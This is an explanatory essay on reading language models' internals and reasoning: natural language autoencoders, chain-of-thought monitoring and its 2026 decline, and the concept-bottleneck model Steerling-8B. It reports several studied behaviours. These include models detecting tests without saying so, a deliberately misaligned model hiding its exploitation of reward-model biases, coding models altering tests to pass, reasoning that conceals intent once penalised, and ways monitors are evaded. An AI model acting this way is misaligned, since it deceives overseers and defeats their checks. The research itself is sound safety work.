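Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, produce unprompted descriptions of a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two adapted copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the snippets and produces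 an activation.

1. Record an activation *h* while the original model reads some text.
2. Let the verbaliser write descriptions of *h*.
3. Let the reconstructor turn each description *z* back into an activation, and measure the error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction.
4. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to bring its output closer to *h*.

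Training favours a description with an error of 0.3 over one with an error of 0.5, even if the second is truer. The objective also doesn't require readable English. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to look at a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style.

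The summaries alone give an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and ran five tests with known answers, such as whether a description reveals a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus score's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions became more informative, but not whether they contain anything beyond what is in the text.

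### What the descriptions found in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present most of their findings as hypotheses and check them by other methods. The checks differ a good deal in strength.

The strongest case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They could check these examples without trusting the NLA, and they could fix them.

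In another case, a user asked Opus to do a sum with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing features for "ends with 91" that were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where Opus misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and not planned to deceive.

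The researchers checked other descriptions by editing them. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus wrote a second ending in "rabbit", and the description at the line break already contained the word "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and other words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation at that point. "Rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the steering worked only about half the time. Inserting the activation rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus.

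Adding a vector for "mouse" might just make the model say "mouse". A second edit avoids this problem. Opus had been asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that, because the added vector carries the meaning of the edit, the model may be responding as it would to a prompt that says even numbers are penalised. In that case, the result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation is a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

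### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers worry that a model will behave well only when it detects a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness of testing that Opus 4.6 did not express. They generated descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any description showed such awareness. They flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In seven of the 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never expressed it.

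The percentages depend heavily on the 50-token rule. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts. The higher rates are meaningful because the rate on ordinary conversations is low, and the researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

They also checked that flags became more common when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and less common when they steered it away. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce flags too. Šekrst and Geld object that a model that merely registered that a prompt looked artificial would pass the same checks. Their objection seems right for the realism edits and the comparison with ordinary use. The steering vectors came from prompts that either told the model it was being tested or did not, so they are more closely tied to the idea of a test, but still not to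 a belief that one is happening.

The method can also miss awareness. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because the tokens were sampled at random and the remark takes up a tiny part of a long response. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention the suspicion either.

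### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training included text about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned these behaviors exploited reward-model biases.

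| What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|
| NLA, no training data | Won 12–15% of the time |
| Other interpretability tools, no training data | Won less than 3% of the time |
| NLA and all the training data | Did better than with the data alone |
| NLA and only the data containing the invented study | No better than with search alone |

A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text as the NLA had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA helped auditors connect a habit to its cause, but not find more habits. Its success depended on the layer it was trained on. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea.

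Without training data, auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights already encoded the invented study. A description that mentions the study may therefore draw on the verbaliser's own memory as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens the result as evidence that the NLA translates activations accurately.

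### Private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that people misread. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "penalised" whenever an activation represented a reward, and the reconstructor learned to read the word that way. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a person would think the activation represented a penalty. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that people will read the descriptions correctly.

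Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for codes hidden in wording or order by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling the snippets and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. Some early runs without the initial summaries did degenerate into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose, so hidden codes are a real risk. The test also can't detect the swap of "rewarded" and "penalised", because a faithful French translation would preserve it.

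Denamganaï tested for private conventions by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different NLA. For an NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was at least as good as the NLA's own at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For one built on Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that this pair had developed some private conventions.

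### Guesses from context

The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can add plausible inferences that were not in the activation. It can also get a good reward just by summarising the text. Denamganaï therefore tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell what is true. Another model read each description and tried to pick the true account of the conversation from up to nine accounts, where the false ones changed one or two claims. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one. Like Mayne and colleagues, Denamganaï converts the score into a gain, which is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline. The baseline here is the reader's score when given a description of a different conversation.

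For Qwen, the score was 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, a gain of 12%, and for Gemma the gain was about 25%. A reader given the transcript itself gained 92–100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from, so they seem to capture the gist and lose the details. Part of the loss may occur before the verbaliser, since a linear probe on Qwen's activations did little better. Auditors also read descriptions at many tokens, whereas this test used one description per conversation.

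In a second test, Denamganaï checked whether a hint had caused the models' answers, which the transcript doesn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions with the hint and again without it. A probe could partly detect the hint's influence from the activation at the answer (it scored 0.72–0.87, where 0.5 is chance). But none of the descriptions at that position mentioned a hint, and readers gained at most 8% from them. The translation left out information that was available in the activation. This is a serious failure for a safety tool, although the result comes from two fairly small models and a single position.

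Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a more favourable result. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. The model was more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question. So the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but does not readily report.

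### Invented details

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about finer details. For example, given a passage on Korean history, the NLA might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims tend to recur at neighbouring tokens, and that deleting them harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns help identify true claims on average, but the second is unreliable for any single claim. Readers also cannot check claims about the model's reasoning against the text, as they can with claims about what the text says.

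Zhang and Turner tested directly whether reconstruction rewards true statements. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one of them in the usual way. For the other, Claude wrote the initial summaries and was instructed to make every statement false.

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
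| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the two had nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. One likely reason the scores were so close is that the false summaries still quoted the final word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which covers that word, scored 0.67, so the other paragraphs can be mostly wrong without lowering the score much. Reinforcement learning also made the usual NLA less truthful.

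Training did remove useless material. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish activations. False claims that vary with the text are harder to remove, because the reconstructor can learn to use them.

These results do not invalidate the discovery of the faulty training data, which rests on the data themselves. They do mean that a description is weak evidence until someone has checked it another way. Checking also takes work, because each description is about 500 tokens long, and reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

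### Training for accurate translation

Rewarding the translator for truth as well as reconstruction can improve translation. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little harm on most other tests. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. They also found that some useful content, such as the techniques a model used to solve maths problems, became rarer in long training runs even as reconstruction improved.

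Denamganaï proposes training the NLA so that a reader can tell a true account from similar false ones. For claims about a model's processing, the training would need cases where researchers know the answer, such as the reruns without a hint. Researchers could create more such cases by editing descriptions. For example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description "the model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" should change the model's rhyme, and training could reward the NLA when it does. This would apply the agreement condition from the Guide Labs definition to sentences.

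Developers could also train the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the Jacobian lens. Removing the representations of these words undid most of the improvement. Training a model on what it would say about a situation can therefore change the representations that guide its actions. Gurnee and colleagues aimed to improve behaviour, but developers could use similar training to make a model's reports match causes that experiments have established.

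The translation would also have to stay accurate as the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* reports that an NLA loses little explained variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. However, explained variance does not measure whether the translations are true, so developers would have to repeat the tests with known answers after each substantial round of training.

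Developers would also have to be careful about what they reward. If training penalised a model whenever descriptions of its internal activity mentioned deception, the model could improve its score by becoming honest or by representing deception in a form that the verbaliser does not translate. To tell these apart, developers would need evidence not used in training, such as the model's behaviour in new situations or a held-out probe.

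## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Translation matters less when a model already reasons in words. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody designed the transformer to make reasoning readable, but its architecture forces long computations into text. Newer architectures relax that constraint, so readable reasoning has become a design choice.

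### Why long computations pass through text

Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have produced, at its own token position or an earlier one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so before it writes its first token, a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 96 layers. A longer prompt adds more parallel computation but doesn't raise this limit.

Each token the model generates becomes the input to the bottom layer at the next position, where the computation can continue. Later positions can also use activations from earlier ones, but only from lower layers to higher, so only the token can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. If GPT-3 generates 1,000 tokens, a computation can run through as many as 96,000 layers, provided it passes through the text at least once every 96 layers. Each token carries little information compared with the model's internal state.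 One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons developers can monitor models through their reasoning. The other is that models struggled to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier evidence that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks.

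However, a task that looks long may not need many steps in sequence. Suppose a prompt lists several thousand numbered boxes, each containing the number of an earlier box, and asks where 1,000 hops from the last box lead. Following the hops one at a time takes 1,000 steps. But one layer could work out where two hops lead from every box at once, the next layer could do the same for four hops, and the tenth would reach 1,024. A model that had learned this shortcut could answer immediately. Also, the argument shows only that the information goes through the text, not that a person can understand it.

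### Architectures that feed activations back

Developers can let a model reason without writing text by feeding its activations back into the network instead of tokens. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced a method for this called Coconut, in which the model uses the residual stream after the last layer as its next input, in place of a token's embedding. They call this continuous thought, and the model can repeat the step many times before it writes anything.

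Recurrent depth, or looping, passes the stream through the same layers several times before the model picks a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a 2025 model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. It has two initial layers, four repeated layers, and two final layers. The table compares what different designs could do with eight layers.

| Design | What the model feeds back before writing a token | Longest chain before a token |
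|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing | 8 layers |
| Recurrent depth, 32 loops | Activations, within each position | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers |
| Continuous thought, 100 passes | Activations, from one position to the next | 8 × 100 = 800 layers |

A fixed number of loops still limits how long a computation can run without passing through text. Continuous thought removes that limit unless the developer caps the number of passes. The 2025 model's results fit the idea that extra depth helps with sequential work. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on maths word problems and programming kept improving.

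A model can also keep writing normal text while the text carries less of the computation. Raschka describes an August 2026 design that combines each new token with the final activations from the previous position, so the token is no longer the only information passed from the last layer back to the first. In a model with a billion weights, this shortened the reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

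Developers have good commercial reasons to use these designs. Raschka reports an estimate from September 2026 that looped models need about 7–18% less training compute than comparable ordinary models to reach the same loss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks the field will probably move to reasoning in activations eventually, because activations hold much more information than tokens. The team expects this move to break chain-of-thought monitoring.

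Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of GPT-6 Astra, and that safety experts were alarmed. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring is getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but doubts this explains its less informative reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, most long computations in Astra still have to pass through text, because a factor of two is small compared with the differences in the table.

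### Inserting a hint

Even if a computation has to pass through text, the text may leave out what decided the answer. The usual test for this adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a remark that gives a wrong option as a professor's answer. If 200 answers switch to the professor's option, the remark probably caused most of those switches. Some answers change from run to run, so researchers have to estimate how many would have switched by chance. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 50 of the 200 cases, the model scores 25%.

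Two studies from 2023 established the approach. Turpin and colleagues found that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the edited text.

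*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known results for reasoning models. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern that marked one option, and an answer that the model appeared to have obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models with rewards for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

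Other researchers have found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to opposite questions and support it with different arguments. If a model says yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, something other than the stated arguments probably influenced its answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

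All of these tests compare outputs, so they can show that a cause is missing from the text, but not what the model computed instead. The influences they test also take very little computation. A model can adopt a professor's answer in a few steps, so the serial-depth argument gives no reason to expect its reasoning to mention the professor. A score of 25% is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing about it.

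### Reasoning that reveals enough

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be useful even if the reasoning doesn't describe everything the model does. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend it alongside other methods because it can reveal an intention to misbehave. Suppose a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will change the test so that it always passes. This leaves out nearly all of the computation behind the code, but it is enough for a monitor to step in. Monitorability is how well someone can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as test tampering, so an omission matters only if it hides something the monitor needs.

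Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test. One changes something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and asks a monitor whether the change affected the answer. Another gives the model a problem with few possible solutions and asks the monitor which steps the model took. A third asks the monitor to predict a property of the result, for instance whether the model cheated on a coding task. The main score is essentially a product:

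score = share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work. Monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three causes of a low score: the reasoning lacks the relevant information, the reasoning contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the reasoning is clear but the monitor misjudges it. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps some cases of the second, but not the first, because it cannot recover information that the model never wrote down.

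### The decline in 2026

That missing information is a growing problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss) falls. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

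This is consistent with the serial-depth argument. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but a better-trained model can do more in each step, as in the shortcut with the boxes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the change on competition maths problems that models had to answer without written reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The figure was 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

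OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports these figures, also compares the two models on tests like those of Guan and colleagues. A monitor reading only the reasoning did worse with Astra for most reasoning lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, and the gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was similar in length. Getting Astra to write more might reverse that part of the decline.

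Some differences remained at longer lengths. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. The hint tests measure this same failure. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, an improvement that a monitor reading only the chain of thought would have missed. Overall, though, monitors that saw everything, including the actions and final answers, also did worse with Astra than with Sol.

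The assumption that models can't control their reasoning has weakened. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring. By September, AISI had found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though both did much worse over long stretches. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found its style more compressed and more of its phrases unclear.

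OpenAI reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol and does not seem able to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. But developers want monitoring partly to check reports of good behaviour, and that check has become weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from AISI, likewise finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

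### Limiting what a model can do unwritten

A developer who wants to preserve written reasoning could choose not to feed activations back, or could limit the number of loops. This would give up the 7–18% saving in training compute, a substantial but not prohibitive loss. Guan and colleagues suggest another option: replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be just as capable on a task and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

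These measures cannot stop the decline on their own, because unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining even when depth barely changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and calls on leading developers to publish how their models' unwritten abilities change with perplexity. Developers could prevent the improvement by not training better base models, but few would accept that just to keep the reasoning readable, so measuring the ability directly is more realistic. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes having developers show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe with what it can do in a single pass. A limit on loops would make that easier to show.

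### Keeping training pressure off the reasoning

Developers can also avoid training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for writing about misbehaviour, most of the misbehaviour continued, but their written reasoning no longer revealed the intent. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) explains that OpenAI has therefore tried to reward only the results of reasoning, without supervising the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look presentable.

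The rule against supervising a model's reasoning during training has few drawbacks, but it is difficult to follow consistently. Pachocki points out that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. OpenAI has also graded some models' reasoning by accident. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and a reviewer at Redwood Research wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The rule also doesn't help with tasks that a model no longer needs to reason through in text.

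Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take the opposite approach and reward reasoning for being informative about the model's output:

information = uncertainty about the output given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the reasoning

If the prompt leaves four answers equally likely and the reasoning settles which one the model will give, the reasoning supplies two bits of information about the answer. The reward uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Training with this reward was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because of training against a monitor, and it improved monitorability in all of them.

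This is promising, but the training rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whether or not it names the cause. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is C" predicts the answer perfectly even if it never mentions the professor. The researchers report that faithfulness improved along with monitorability, but say the gains still need testing under further training and against models that try to evade a monitor. Hint tests kept out of the training would be a good check, because they directly measure whether the reasoning mentions the cause.

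### Relying on internal tools instead

The remaining option is to let written reasoning decline and monitor activations. Google DeepMind's team and the safety-case roadmap both suggest training translators for reasoning that is no longer in text. Existing tools that turn activations into words invent details and can leave out a hint even when a probe detects its influence. A translator would face the same problems, and developers would depend on it more because they would have no written reasoning to fall back on.

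Probes take little compute and don't depend on what a model writes, so developers need them for behaviour that involves little reasoning. Pachocki wants to combine them with chain-of-thought monitoring, which seems better than replacing one with the other. Researchers can use written reasoning to test the tools that read a model's activations. When a model writes that it is following the professor's suggestion, a probe for that influence should detect it, and a translation of the activations should include it. If developers gave up the readable reasoning, they would lose many of these test cases just as they came to depend on the tools.

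## Routing predictions through named concepts

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Another way to get readable explanations is to make the network's predictions depend on named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck model, for classifiers in 2020. The first half of the model scores an input on concepts people have chosen, and the second half predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score a photograph 0.9 for "yellow breast" and 0.1 for "hooked beak", then combine the scores using fixed weights to choose a species. If a score is wrong, a person can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

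Training such a model requires concept labels as well as correct answers. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe two losses, one that penalises wrong concept scores and another that penalises wrong answers. A modest list of labels may be enough for identifying birds, but nobody can list everything that affects the next word of a text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models and added a channel of unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss.

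Guide Labs applied this idea on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that it released in February 2026. The model has 33,732 labelled concepts, which the company calls "known", and 101,196 unlabelled ones, which it calls "unknown".

### Labelling a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so the researchers built one with a three-stage system called Atlas. They first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. An open language model from Mistral then gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for features such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates.

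In the second stage, the researchers sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model scored how well the tags in each cluster fit together, and they discarded about 17,000 clusters with low scores. The model named and described the rest, and the researchers merged those that meant nearly the same thing. In the third stage, they trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any text, along with about 125 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment. It labelled about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

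The labels became less accurate at each step. A judge model scored them from 1 (absent from the text) to 5 (central to it), giving the original tags an average of 3.62, the concepts that replaced them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. The researchers counted any score of at least 2 as a success, although a 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge on matched samples. Even so, Steerling-8B learned its concepts partly from text in which they were barely present.

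A language model can also give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers tested whether people could name the concepts themselves. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift in text with that label. A word's lift is its frequency in that text divided by its frequency overall. If "lease" makes up one word in 500 in text about tenancy and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name the concepts. They found a recognisable concept 55% of the time, rated the list borderline 27%, and called it incoherent or noisy 17%.

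Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written. Names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. The study covered only about one in a thousand of the concepts. It also tested only labels and text, so it cannot show that a variable inside Steerling-8B stands for the concept after training.

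### Splitting the final state

Before unembedding the state after the last layer, *h*, Steerling-8B uses it to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of numbers like the one for each token. The known part of the state, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part, û, is the same sum for the unknown concepts. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones count. The residual, ε, is whatever these sums leave over:

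ε = h − k̂ − û

new state = k̂ + û + ε

The unembedding table is linear, so every logit is the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the made-up example below, the state has two numbers, and the logit of "Paris" is the first number plus twice the second.

| Part of the state | Value | Contribution to the logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 |
| Unknown concepts | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
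| Residual | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.0) | 4.0 |

The known part divides further into the contributions of individual concepts. For example, if the embedding of "France" would add 1.0 to the logit at full activation, and the concept's activation is 0.8, then "France" contributes 0.8.

This split is exact for any choice of concepts, because when we put the definition of ε into the second equation, k̂ and û cancel and leave *h*, as Madsen and colleagues also note. Even if the embedding of "France" were a random list of numbers, the residual would make up the difference and the logit would still be 4.0. The error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a match in the same way.

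The cancellation also complicates the claim that the concepts are part of the computation. If someone turns "France" down while holding the residual fixed, the logit changes by exactly the predicted amount, but if the model recalculates the residual, the logit does not change. Training partly justifies holding the residual fixed, because the researchers randomly dropped parts of it, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage predictions that depend on it.

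Deleting the residual is a better test, because the output then depends only on the concepts. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. So the two groups of concepts together carry most of what the model needs for those tasks.

Training a model without a residual from the start lowers accuracy more. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes such a model, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. In a later comparison of models with about 1.5 billion weights, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from about 0.36 to 0.31, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

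### The masking objective and four losses

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next token. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each block of 64 with a mask token, and the model predicts the missing tokens from the rest of the block and all earlier blocks. To write text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns to treat a mask as missing information, which helps in testing which words matter. The concept layer also works in ordinary next-token models.

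Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights. The first is the error in predicting the masked tokens.

The second, the concept loss, compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and does not indicate which token expresses the concept. The model therefore combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once:

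P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The loss pushes P towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it does not, so it also pushes P towards 0 when the concept is present but Atlas overlooked it.

The third, the reconstruction loss, trains the unknown concepts to make up the difference between *h* and the sum of the correctly labelled concepts, which keeps the residual small. The fourth, the independence loss, applies a penalty when the unknown and known parts vary together, to keep them from duplicating each other, but it detects only linear relationships.

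Early in training, the known activations are little better than guesses, so the researchers used teacher forcing, building the known part of the state from the correct labels instead of the model's own activations. They did this every time at first and half the time from midway through the main training run. They then reduced it to zero over a shorter second phase, because no labels are available when people use the model.

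### The named share of a prediction

Guide Labs' measure of coverage is called concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the "Paris" example, this is 3.5 / 4.0, or 0.875. Steerling-8B averages almost the same, 0.876. But named concepts contribute only 1.0 of the example's 4.0, or 0.25. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture whatever the named ones miss, so a high score mainly shows that this training worked. None of Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measures the named concepts' share separately.

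Morishige (2026), an outside engineer, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that known concepts made up 7–18% of the model's internal state at each token, and unknown concepts made up the majority. One sentence is weak evidence, and a share of the internal state may differ from a share of a logit. If this result is typical, though, coverage falls from 0.876 to below 0.2 when only named concepts are counted.

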